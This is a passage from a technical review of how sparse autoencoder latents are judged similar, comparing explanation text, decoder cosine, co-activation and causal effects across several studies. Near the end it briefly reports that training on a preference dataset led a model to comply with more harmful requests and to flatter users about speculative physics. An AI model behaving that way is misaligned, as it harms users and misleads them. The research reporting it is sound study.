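McCann has not yet run this test, which would avoid EleutherAI's problem by excluding passages that activate both latents. Near-duplicates would be harder to score, since few passages may activate only one of them, and the difference may then depend on whether a weak activation falls just above or below zero. A low score for such a pair could mean that the latents differ too little for any explanation to separate them.

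Explanations can also make latents seem more different than they are. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a 2026 study of feature extraction and steering, looked at five coffee latents in a single layer, each with its own description. The researchers chose ten words to fit each description and expected every latent to respond most strongly to its own words, but they couldn't tell the five apart by their activations. The test used isolated words and phrases, so the latents might still differ in longer passages.

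### Near-duplicates and wider neighbourhoods

Two measures can overlap far more than chance even if they agree only on near-duplicates. Suppose that each latent in a dictionary of 16,384 has one near-duplicate, which ranks first by both decoder cosine and explanation similarity. If the other nine neighbours in each list of ten are independent of those in the other list, the two lists will share about one latent, the near-duplicate. That 10% overlap is more than 160 times the 0.06% (10/16,383) expected by chance.

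Overlap above chance is very weak evidence that the two measures give similar neighbours. If each measure gives ten neighbours for each of 1,000 latents, about six of the 10,000 entries would match by chance. An overlap of 100 would be far above chance, but 99% of the entries would still differ.

Song and colleagues' ratings suggest that agreement weakens well before decoder cosine falls to chance. In the two bins between 0.20 and 0.58, the average ratings were 3.27 and 4.12, much closer to the roughly 2 for unrelated latents than to the 8.28 for close matches. Many of a latent's more distant neighbours could lie in this range. But the pairs in these bins may understate the agreement, because their latents have no close counterpart in the other dictionary. Such latents tend to be rarer and may be harder to explain.

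Repeated explanations can also make lists of nearest neighbours arbitrary. If 101 latents in one dictionary all had the label "plural nouns", each would have 100 neighbours with a similarity of exactly 1. A list of the ten nearest could contain any ten of those 100, and two random choices of ten would share only one latent on average. The list could therefore disagree with the decoder neighbours simply because of how the software breaks ties.

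### Measuring all four on one dictionary

No published study appears to have measured explanation similarity, decoder cosine, co-activation and causal similarity on the same dictionary. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* labels latents and counts how often every pair occurs together, but it uses the results to explore collections of text rather than to compare the measures. Suvorikova and colleagues cover the other three measures but not explanation similarity. An adequate comparison would have to examine neighbourhoods directly and rule out the other sources of agreement described above.

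The basic quantity would be the overlap of nearest neighbours. If A_k(i) and B_k(i) are the k latents closest to latent i under two measures, the average overlap over n latents is

O_k = (1/n) Σ_i |A_k(i) ∩ B_k(i)| / k.

The researchers should report the overlap for all six pairs of the four measures at several values of k, such as 1, 10 and 100. They should then remove near-duplicates from every list and repeat the calculation to show how much agreement remains. Where latents are tied, they should average the overlap over many random orders.

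Rank correlation would show whether two measures agree beyond the top of the list. It should be computed separately for each latent, across all its possible neighbours, and then averaged. Pooling all pairs can be misleading because some latents are highly similar to nearly all others. For example, a latent that fires on half of all tokens might co-activate strongly with many others and also have a vague explanation that resembles theirs. The pooled correlation would then be positive even if neither measure helped predict which latents are closest to a particular one.

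#### Explainers, embedders and noise

At least two explainers and two embedders are necessary, because text neighbours may depend on either. The researchers should also have one explainer describe each latent twice, from separate samples of passages. This would show how far explanation similarity agrees with itself, which limits how well it can agree with anything else. If the errors in the two measures are independent, the observed correlation is

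r_observed = r_true × √(R_A R_B),

where R_A and R_B are the correlations of each measure with a repeat of itself. Decoder cosine has R = 1 for a fixed dictionary. If explanation similarity had R = 0.5, even a perfect underlying relationship would appear as a correlation of 0.71, and an observed 0.42 would correspond to a true value of 0.59. A low overlap could therefore mean that the explanations are noisy, and the repeated explanations would help to separate this from real disagreement.

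Researchers can also compare explanations without an embedder. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses a baseline that gives a new latent the explanation of the known latent with the most similar vector. In a four-way comparison, researchers could test how well the explanation of a latent's neighbour predicts when the latent itself fires. If it predicts this almost as well as the latent's own explanation, the two latents are similar in a sense that doesn't depend on how their explanations are worded. The same test would work for neighbours chosen by co-activation or causal similarity.

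#### Shared tokens and firing frequency

Explanations come from activating passages, so they have a built-in link with co-activation. The researchers could weaken this link by writing the explanations from one half of the texts and computing co-activation on the other. They could weaken it further by never giving the explainer the same passage for both latents in a pair.

This would still leave latents that fire on the same words in different passages. To see how much of the agreement comes from shared words, one could measure the overlap c between the tokens that most activate each pair and compute the partial correlation

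r_td·c = (r_td − r_tc r_dc) / √[(1 − r_tc²)(1 − r_dc²)],

where t is explanation similarity and d is decoder cosine. For example, if text and decoder cosine have a correlation of 0.42, and token overlap has a correlation of 0.6 with text and 0.5 with decoder cosine, the partial correlation is only 0.17. Most of the apparent agreement would then be about which words activate the latents. That may be a real part of their meaning, but it is a narrower finding than agreement on concepts.

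Firing frequency needs a similar control. Instead of comparing the overlap with k/N, the researchers could shuffle explanations among latents that fire about equally often and recompute the overlap many times. They could then shuffle only among latents that also share their most common activating token. If the real overlap is no higher than the overlap after this second shuffle, the text adds nothing beyond frequency and that token.

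An SAE trained on a language model with random weights would be another useful comparison. McCann cites earlier work that found similar explanation scores for SAEs trained on random models and on trained ones. A random model has learned nothing from text, but its activations still depend on its input tokens, so the SAE's latents can have explanations and neighbours. Any agreement between explanation text and geometry in this SAE would have to come from the tokens and the architecture.

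#### Finding causal neighbours

Causal similarity is the hardest of the four measures to compute for a whole dictionary, but two shortcuts reduce the work. If the output covers a single token, two latents that never fire on the same token have a causal similarity of exactly 0, so comparing them requires no ablation. If 100 latents fire on a token, ablating each one once gives the effects needed to compare all 4,950 pairs.

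Rare latents would still need many passages. For these, the researchers could compute causal similarity only for a shortlist made up of the 50 closest latents by each of the other three measures (text, direction and co-activation). This shortlist would tend to exaggerate how well causal similarity agrees with those measures, because it leaves out causal neighbours that fall outside the top 50 on all three. To estimate how many are missing, the researchers could add a few hundred latents chosen at random from those that sometimes fire with the one under study.

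The results also need error bars, which researchers should compute by resampling whole documents because tokens from one document are not independent. Suvorikova and colleagues do this for co-activation, but their confidence intervals don't cover causal similarity, which they say needs a separate analysis. Resampling documents can't measure how much the neighbourhoods depend on the dictionary. That requires repeating the whole comparison on at least one SAE trained from another seed.

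## How the explainer's vocabulary shapes which latents look related

An embedder compares only the text of the explanations, so the way the explainer describes latents can make unrelated ones look related or hide a real relation. The explainer is usually given only a latent's strongest activations and produces one short phrase. It also tends to name topics, and it describes latents using concepts that people already have.

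### Which examples the explainer sees

*Activation Pattern SVD*, a proposal for interpreting SAEs, warns that conclusions drawn from the few passages on which a latent fires most strongly can be wrong for most of the passages on which it fires. Two latents could get the same explanation just because their strongest passages are alike. For example, one that fires on bad weather and one that fires on loud noises might both fire most strongly on thunderstorms. The proposal is to put the activations of many latents on many texts into one table and find its main patterns with singular value decomposition. This would group latents by when they fire, before anyone describes them, so it is close to measuring co-activation.

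Activating passages also don't show where a latent doesn't fire. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such gaps without using explanations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a latent and asked for ten new ones with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages on which it fires. For example, a latent for watermelons should also fire on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

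They sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent dictionary for Gemma-2-2B and kept the 2,061 that fired often enough to test and still fired on shortened passages. Of these, 1,347 had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning their explanations predicted very well when the latents fire. Yet 82 of these 1,347 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth.

With only ten passages per latent, chance could account for some of the 82. A latent that fires on 80% of suitable passages has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. If all 1,347 latents were like this, about 44 would have a measured sensitivity of 0.5 or less. But such a latent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of firing on two or fewer, so chance can't explain the 23 that did. The new passages also seem to have been fair tests. Human judges who didn't know where each passage came from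 rated 79% of those that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Low sensitivity can make two latents look more alike than they are. If two latents share an explanation and each responds to half of the passages that fit it, their explanation similarity is 1, but their Jaccard overlap on those passages could be anything from 0 (opposite halves) to 1 (the same half). Absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Tian and colleagues found lower average sensitivity in wider SAEs across seven variants, so this problem may become more common as dictionaries grow.

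### The same meaning in Serbian

People write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one script into the other without losing anything. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used this to change the script of a text without changing its language, wording or meaning.

The study used 300 sentences from news, instructional and travel texts, each in four versions: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic script. Each version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for a total of 3,600 texts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which latents fired on the last token, using a dictionary of 16,384 latents for each layer.

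To test the explanations, Karne selected latents that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These two texts differ in script, language and wording, so a latent that fires on both probably responds to something in their meaning. Karne then took the latents' explanations from Neuronpedia and discarded those that described form instead of content. If the remaining explanations were right, the latents should also fire on every other version of the sentence. The table shows how often they did not:

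| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the latents missed an average of 30.1% of the Serbian texts, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. They missed texts in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as those in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48), although layer 16 showed no clear difference. One layer 53 latent, explained as "political leaders", fired on three versions of a sentence about a leader's advice to developing countries, but not on the Serbian Cyrillic version. A layer 40 latent for "diseases and conditions" missed only the Serbian Latin version of its sentence.

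Karne got almost the same results with explanations from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite. At layer 53, the ratio between the scripts was 1.35 with one explainer and 1.36 with the other. The problem is therefore unlikely to be one explainer's choice of words. But the explanations could still be incomplete. If both explainers read mostly English examples, neither had any evidence that the latent was less reliable in Serbian.

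Two latents with the same explanation could therefore activate together much more often in English than in Serbian. At the layer 53 rates, two "political leaders" latents that miss passages independently of each other would have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.86 on English paraphrases that fit the explanation. The overlap would be about 0.49 on the Serbian Cyrillic versions, although their explanation similarity would be 1 in both languages.

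The gap between English and Serbian is probably smaller than the table suggests. Karne chose latents that fired on English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which favours those two languages. Karne describes the Serbian figures as upper bounds. The comparison between the Serbian scripts avoids this bias because the selection used one text in each script and neither was Serbian. Misses are also harder to interpret because only the last token was checked, and a latent could have fired earlier in the sentence. When a specific latent doesn't fire, a more general one may fire instead, so the model may still represent the content.

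Training data could explain the order of the languages. English is the main language of 40–45% of web pages in recent crawls, Russian of 6–7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%. Serbian pages also seem to use Latin script more than Cyrillic. Karne didn't test this explanation directly. The results come only from Gemma models, though the smaller 1B and 12B versions showed the same pattern.

### One short phrase

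Short phrases can distinguish more latents than a dictionary contains. Telling 262,144 latents apart takes 18 bits of information, and three words from a vocabulary of 2,000 can carry up to 33 bits. In practice, explanations use few of the possible phrases. Even the human experts whose labels McCann examined often gave several latents the same label.

Some scoring methods give little reason to write more specific explanations. In simulation scoring, a language model reads an explanation and predicts the latent's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. EleutherAI pointed out in 2024 that a broad explanation can score well. In its "stop" example, a simulator that marks every "stop" still achieves a high correlation.

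Asking a language model to write new text from an explanation is a harder test. He and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to the Dart programming language. Neuronpedia's explanation was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", and text written from it, about a button in an HTML template, didn't activate the latent. He and colleagues' explanation named the Dart library and several of its classes, and text written from it produced an activation of 135.5. The highest value previously recorded for the latent was 80.6.

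In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, only 21.0% of attempts to activate latents succeeded when they used Neuronpedia's default explanations, which GPT-4o-mini wrote. With explanations by Claude Sonnet 4.5, 40.0% succeeded, so a better explainer can recover much of the missing detail without any change to the latents. In early trials, Tian and colleagues found that adding automatic explanations to the examples in their prompt for new passages made the passages less likely to activate the latent. They thought the explanations were sometimes too general and imprecise, so the examples worked better alone.

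A single phrase describes a latent even less well when the latent responds to several unrelated things. If a latent fires on tax forms and on birdsong, the explainer can mention only one of them, and the latent's text neighbours will then reflect half of what it does. Or the explainer can use a phrase vague enough to cover both, and the neighbours may then just be other latents with vague explanations.

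### Topics, spelling and function

Explainers often describe what passages are about even when the latent responds to a particular word. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) trains a model to explain latents from their decoder vectors, without any passages, and compares its explanations with Neuronpedia's. One latent always fires most strongly on the word "forever". Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the trained model's was "forever". Neuronpedia's explanation would place the latent near others about permanence, even if the latent never fires on "eternal" or "lasting".

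Passage-based explanations can also identify form when there is no topic to obscure it. Another latent fires on words that begin with "gu", such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume". Neuronpedia's explanation was "Gu followed by letters or syllables", and the new model's was "gu- prefix". The new model also sometimes includes topics in its explanations. It explained a latent that peaks on the word "lively" as "lively atmosphere", although the word also appeared in passages about debates and music.

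Whether an explanation describes a latent's meaning or its form can depend on the explainer. For one latent in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia lists GPT-3.5-turbo's explanation, "phrases indicating inclusion or comparison among multiple entities", and GPT-4o-mini's, "the word “Among” frequently used in statistical or analytical contexts". The explanations closest in text to the first would probably be about comparisons and membership, while those closest to the second would probably be about single words or statistics.

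*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* avoids the explainer by comparing a latent's weights with the model's vocabulary. For each token v, let e_v be the vector that represents the token when the model reads it and o_v the vector from which the model computes its logit. Apart from a normalisation step before the output, the two scores for latent j are

read_j(v) = u_j · e_v and write_j(v) = d_j · o_v.

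Tokens with high read scores tend to make the latent fire, and those with high write scores become more likely when it does. In layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B, one latent promotes "Ex", "ex", "EX" and "exh", which share only their spelling. Another promotes words for "your" in several languages, including English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean.

In the paper, a latent counted as "semantic" if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. Using write scores, about 24% of latents in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed, averaged over layers. These shares depend heavily on the cut-offs, which were the median values in one layer. In that layer, 12.5% of latents would pass if the three criteria were independent, and 50% if they always agreed. The spelling criterion also has the opposite bias to an explainer that looks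 for topics, because a latent that promotes differently spelled synonyms is more likely to fail.

Ablation gives better evidence that the write scores mean something. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed semantic latents one at a time and measured the change in the logit of each latent's top token. For comparison, they removed another latent that fired at the same position with a decoder contribution of similar size. Removing the semantic latent had the larger effect in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the semantic latents and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the others.

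Many of the latents that failed may have functions that don't correspond to a topic or a word. Attention in the next layer lets each position look up information from earlier positions, and a latent can change what a position looks for or how strongly later positions attend to it. Such latents are most involved in attention in the middle layers, where fewer of Gemma's latents promote recognisable tokens. An explainer that is given only activating passages would have to describe whatever those passages have in common. Two latents that direct attention in the same way could get unrelated explanations if one does it in recipes and the other in legal texts.

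### What a readable explanation proves

A latent can have a good explanation even when its decoder vector is largely random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and versions with some parts fixed at random values. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder vector started in a random direction and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with that direction throughout training.

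GPT-4o-mini explained 200 latents from each SAE using up to 15 of their strongest passages. It then used each explanation to sort 100 other passages, half of which activated the latent. Its accuracy was 0.87 for the random baselines in the paper's main comparison and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. For soft-frozen latents in the BatchTopK design, it was 0.88. Latents from the constrained SAEs had explanations such as "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals", which would look normal on a map of explanations.

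The soft-frozen vectors could still learn something. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point has up to 36% of its squared length in other directions. If two latents started at right angles and both learned the same new direction, they could be

d_j = 0.8 r_j + 0.6 s and d_k = 0.8 r_k + 0.6 s,

where r_j and r_k are the random starting directions and s is the learned one, all perpendicular and of length one. Their decoder cosine would be 0.36. In an unconstrained SAE, two latents that learned only s would have a cosine of 1. If they fired on the same kinds of text in both SAEs, their explanations could be equally similar each time.

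In the soft-frozen version, the encoder was free to learn, so the latents could still pick out passages with something in common. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7. A readable explanation is therefore good evidence that a latent's activating passages share a property people can name. It is much weaker evidence that the decoder vector is a direction the model uses. It is also weak evidence that the explanation is specific, because the test used random passages instead of passages from neighbouring latents.

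A causal test barely separated the soft-frozen SAEs from the fully trained ones either. Like the Tokyo and Paris test that Hoang and colleagues used, it moved latent values between prompts about two cities. In the main comparison, the soft-frozen SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. BatchTopK SAEs with a completely frozen decoder scored only 0.57–0.62, however, so learned directions did help. The test also edited a set of latents at once. A set can produce the right change even if no single decoder vector in it represents the country well, so success doesn't confirm the explanation of any one latent.

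In a separate experiment with 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, some much more frequent than others, SAEs explained 71% of the variance. But three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues see their results as a criticism of the standard tests rather than of SAEs themselves. Someone who finds a group of latents with related explanations could train a soft-frozen SAE on the same activations and check whether a similar group appears.

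### Concepts without words

An explainer may also fail because the right word doesn't exist. In 2025, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that models and people divide the world into different concepts, so our words don't always match a model's concepts. They proposed inventing words for model concepts that lack them and for human concepts that we want models to learn. As a demonstration, they trained new words that control the length and variety of a model's answers.

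A follow-up from the same year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained the embedding of each new word on examples of a concept while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The model could then describe the word's meaning in English. Some of the descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that people see as unrelated but that have a similar effect on the model's behaviour.

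If a model has concepts that we lack words for, an explainer has to use the nearest human category. Two quite different latents could then get the same explanation because the same category is nearest to both. A single latent that cuts across two human categories could get different explanations on different runs, and so have different text neighbours each time.

But people can describe things they have no word for. They could explain what it was like to keep scrolling through bad news before anyone called it "doomscrolling". A longer explanation can often make up for a missing word, so limiting explanations to one short phrase makes the problem worse. The new-word experiments also started mainly from concepts that people already had, such as length and flattery. They show that one word can be enough to control a concept in a model, but not that models have many concepts we couldn't describe.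 The machine-only synonyms are closer to evidence that models have such concepts, though an odd response to a word may not involve a concept at all.

Latents that fire reliably but have poor explanations are good candidates for unnamed concepts. Tian and colleagues found some latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores, but most of these looked interpretable when the researchers inspected them, and the low scores mainly reflected errors in the automatic test. This is only weak evidence that unnamed concepts are uncommon, because a latent would have seemed insensitive if GPT-4.1-mini couldn't recognise its pattern well enough to write new examples of it. The selection also excluded almost 80% of the latents, including the rare ones.

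Karne's study gives stronger evidence that models and people share many distinctions. Besides testing explanations, Karne compared the sets of latents that fired on different versions of a sentence. The mean Jaccard overlap across layers was 0.39 for an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase, compared with 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. If the two sets are the same size, they share about 56% of their latents for the paraphrase and 23% for the unrelated sentence. The Jaccard overlap for paraphrases peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers.

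Smaller changes to a text preserved more of its latents. The mean overlap was 0.73 when only the script of a Serbian sentence changed, 0.63 for an English paraphrase, and 0.50 between Serbian and Russian in the same script. The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B with a different kind of SAE. The overlap in latents therefore seems to largely match translators' judgments of which texts have the same meaning.

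This overlap doesn't show that each shared latent has a good English name. The unrelated sentences differed in topic as well as in exact meaning, so some of the overlap could come from latents for broad subjects such as sport or politics. Comparing the translations with other sentences on the same subject would show how much of the overlap is not due to topic. A latent could also respond to the same property in English and Russian even though neither language has a word for it.

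### Other ways to write explanations

Giving a latent several explanations most directly addresses the limit of one phrase. Karne describes PRISM, a 2025 method by Kopf and colleagues that does this for latents with several meanings. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations, tests them against the SAE and refines them over several rounds. Testing can reveal that an explanation is wrong, which reading a fixed set of passages can't do.

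Similarity is harder to define when each latent has several explanations. If two latents have five explanations each, there are 25 pairs to compare. Suppose the cosines of unrelated explanations have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest cosine among 25 independent pairs would then be about 0.5 by chance. Averaging the pairs can instead hide a real match. If the latents share one meaning exactly and the other 24 pairs have a cosine of 0.3, the average is only 0.33. Weighting each explanation by the share of the latent's activation that it covers would help, because a shared but rare meaning would then count for little.

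More varied examples would help with omissions like those in the Serbian study. Karne suggests choosing activating passages from several languages, or marking latents that behave differently on equivalent texts. An explanation could then be "political leaders, less reliable in Serbian Cyrillic". An embedder might give little weight to the second part, so storing the languages separately from the description would be safer.

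Descriptions based on outputs address a gap that a stronger explainer may not fill. In the Gemma-2-9B layer where Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly doubled the success rate for activating latents, the score for describing their effects on the output rose only from 62.7 to 63.3. The explainer from He and colleagues, which receives the decoder vector, scored 71.0. *Circuit Insights* (2025) works with transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs, and describes latents from the model's weights and the circuits they belong to. For latents that don't depend on context, descriptions from weights matched or exceeded those from activating passages. Context-dependent latents also need the circuit analysis, because a list of tokens can't show which combination makes them fire.

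With output-based descriptions, latents that promote the same words would become neighbours even if they respond to different topics. Latents that respond to similar text would move further apart if their effects differ. Keeping separate input and output descriptions would let users choose which kind of relation to search for.

Direct verbalisation turns a model's internal vectors into text. Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues in 2026, explain whole activations. They can describe several things a model represents at once, but they don't by themselves give each latent a stable explanation to compare with others. Karne adds that their descriptions could be accurate on familiar inputs but fail without warning on others.

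Meng and colleagues' method explains a single latent by adding its decoder vector to a language model's activations at one layer, after which the fine-tuned later layers produce a short phrase. Explanations from the best version, in Gemma-3-27B, agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52.3% of 1,000 randomly chosen latents with reasonably good explanations, and for 56.1% under a stricter quality standard. Without the fine-tuning, the same model's explanations agreed for less than 2%. But agreement with Neuronpedia can't show that the new explanations are better. The model also trained on 48,000 of Neuronpedia's explanations, so it may have learned their errors and vocabulary.

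Because its only information about a latent is the decoder vector, this kind of explainer can't tell apart latents with the same vector that fire on different occasions. It also makes explanation similarity less independent of decoder cosine. Even so, latents with nearly perpendicular vectors can get almost the same explanation. Meng and colleagues give three such pairs, and also show what happened when they reversed the vectors:

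| Explanations of the pair | Explanations after reversal | Decoder cosine |
|---|---|---|
| "lessons learned"; "lessons" | "lesson plan" for both | 0.090 |
| "recent events and time"; "recent events" | "dates and years" for both | 0.178 |
| "accessing information or services"; "more information" | "to do"; "how to do something" | 0.002 |

The later layers might respond similarly to both vectors in a pair despite the angle between them, as in the earlier constructions where perpendicular vectors have the same effect. The matching changes after reversal fit this idea. But training could also have taught the model to use a few familiar phrases for many directions, and Meng and colleagues chose the pairs as examples. Ablating both latents of each pair in the original Gemma model, on passages where they fire together, would show whether they have similar effects there or only similar explanations.

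## Which measure each kind of interpretability claim needs

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that a claim of similarity is incomplete until we specify in what respect two things are alike. In his example of luggage at an airport check-in, a bystander may compare the bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination and owner. Each would sort the bags differently without being wrong.

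A useful measure of similarity has to favour some properties over others. If every class of things counts as a property, any two of n things share exactly 2^(n−2) properties, so all pairs come out equally similar. Decoder cosine favours what latents add to the activation, and co-activation favours when they fire.

Goodman also pointed out that once we say in what respect two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". For example, "these latents are related because they fire on the same tokens" adds nothing to "these latents fire on the same tokens". He concluded that similarity was of little use in philosophy. This may have been too pessimistic, since Amos Tversky and Peter Gärdenfors later developed formal theories of similarity whose weights can change with context. But someone using such a theory still has to specify which properties matter.

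Groups raise a further problem, because every pair of members can share a property even when no property is common to all of them. Goodman imagined three discs, one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. For latents, let r, b and y be perpendicular unit vectors, and let three decoder vectors be (r + b)/√2, (b + y)/√2 and (y + r)/√2. Each pair has a cosine of 0.5, so the rule that Dalili and Mahdavi used for Mistral-7B would put all three in one cluster. Their average has a cosine of 0.82 with each of them, although none of r, b and y is part of all three.

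### Finding latents on a topic

Explanation similarity works well for finding latents on a topic. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses it to search documents by properties such as tone or style of reasoning. The method embeds a query, retrieves the latents whose explanations are closest to it, and ranks documents by a weighted sum of those latents' activations. Using a language model to rerank the latents before ranking the documents improves the results slightly.

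In tests on six collections of 10,000 texts each, this SAE search generally matched or beat ordinary text embeddings. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedder returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned one that repeated itself, because one latent's explanation described that behaviour.

However, finding some latents on a topic doesn't show that they cover it. Only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in the dictionary used for these tests had explanations. The researchers suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, had removed many harmful features. A search for a dangerous topic could therefore find almost nothing even if the model represents the topic well. The text used to write the explanations also matters. When the researchers rewrote them using passages from the Pile and from chat logs, retrieval improved on similar kinds of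 text.

To test coverage, one can collect texts on the topic without using the latents, then count the misses, meaning texts that activate none of the latents found. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no misses in 59 independent texts would be only about 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). Seeing none is therefore fairly good evidence that the rate is below 5%, but only for texts of the same kind. In Karne's study, latents with suitable explanations missed more texts in Serbian than in English.

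### Saying that a model groups concepts

A claim such as "the model groups legal citations with scripture" needs evidence from decoder cosine or co-activation, together with the name of the dictionary and, for co-activation, the texts used to measure it. People sometimes support such a claim by showing that the latents are close together on a map of explanations, but the map shows only how the explainer described them.

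Co-activation may reflect the texts more than the model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* used an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to analyse 10,000 training examples for another model, Tulu-3. Latents for maths, lists and LaTeX in the prompts often occurred with latents for hope in the answers, because answers to maths problems often contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

This link doesn't show that Llama 3.3 represents maths and hope as related. It also couldn't show whether Tulu-3 had learned the habit, so the researchers gave Tulu-3 new prompts. Tulu-3 used the phrase, even in answers to some programming problems, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never did.

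In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of activity in the same dictionary to predict what a model would learn from preference data, in which each prompt comes with a chosen answer and a rejected one. They used an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and the public dataset Dolci.

One analysis grouped latents by whether they fired on the same prompts. Another grouped them by whether the difference between their activations on the chosen and rejected answers varied in the same way across examples. The two groupings can differ. For example, latents for headings and for hyperlinks might rarely fire on the same prompts but both be more active in chosen answers.

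GPT-5-mini described the groups only after they had been formed from activations, so its vocabulary couldn't affect which latents belonged together. For a prompt group A and an answer group R, Bhalla and colleagues then computed

Δ(A, R) = E[u_R | prompt strongly expresses A] − E[u_R | other prompts],

where u_R is how much more active the latents in R are in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. A large positive value predicts that training will make the model express R more often on prompts of type A.

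The R² between predicted and actual changes after training was 0.58 for this prompt-based analysis and 0.9 for one that started from groups of latents active in the answers. The answer-based analysis also suggested that Dolci teaches models to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did comply with more harmful requests in standard tests.

The correlations are good evidence that the groups capture what training changes. They are weaker evidence that GPT-5-mini's descriptions are accurate, because they use only activations. Bhalla and colleagues checked the descriptions separately by reading examples and testing some of the predicted behaviours, such as flattering users who ask about speculative physics.

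### Merging latents into one node of a circuit

An attribution graph shows how a model arrived at its output for one prompt. Anthropic researchers developed the method in 2025 with transcoders instead of ordinary SAEs. Each node is usually a latent at one token position, and each edge estimates how much one node strengthens or weakens another. A graph can have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge them into "supernodes" to make it readable. Birardi (2025) estimates in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* that an experienced person needs about two hours to analyse a single prompt.

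The Anthropic researchers merged latents by hand, according to what mattered for the prompt. When the model had to complete an acronym, three latents responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts and letter cases. Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, and all three latents strengthened the same later nodes. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, the "Michael Jordan" group included a latent that fires more strongly on "synergy". Grouping latents by their explanations might well have excluded it.

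In other cases, they grouped latents by the contexts that activate them, their effects on the output or their connections. They generally wanted the members of a group to push later nodes in the same direction. They also tried clustering latents automatically by decoder vectors or connections, but neither method could produce all the groups they needed.

#### Grouping by optimal transport

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, propose an automatic method. They represent each latent by the K tokens on which it fires most strongly, weighted by activation strength so that the weights add up to one. Each token has a vector z that joins the model's activations for it from every layer, so latents from different layers can be compared. The distance between latents i and j is

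D(i, j) = min_π Σ_p Σ_q π_pq c(z_p, z_q),

where p runs over i's tokens, q over j's tokens, and c is the cost of moving one unit of weight between two tokens. The plan π moves all of i's weight onto j's tokens, and the distance is the cost of the cheapest plan.

Suppose one latent has 70% of its weight on a passage about Dallas and 30% on one about Houston, while another has 40% and 60%. Moving 30% of the weight from Dallas to Houston makes them match. If the two passages are 0.2 apart, the distance between the latents is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Two latents that never fire on the same token have zero token-level co-activation, but the distance between them can still be small if their contexts are similar.

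Cao and colleagues tested the groups by having a language model describe half of a group's members and then use the description to pick out the rest from a mixture with latents from other groups. They did this for 200 circuits, which they reduced from 50 nodes to five groups or from 200 nodes to 20. The scores were:

| Method of grouping | Gemma-2-2B, 50 nodes | GPT-2, 50 nodes | Gemma-2-2B, 200 nodes | GPT-2, 200 nodes |
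|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal transport | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Decoder cosine | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Distance between decoder vectors | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Language model | 0.58 | 0.65 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

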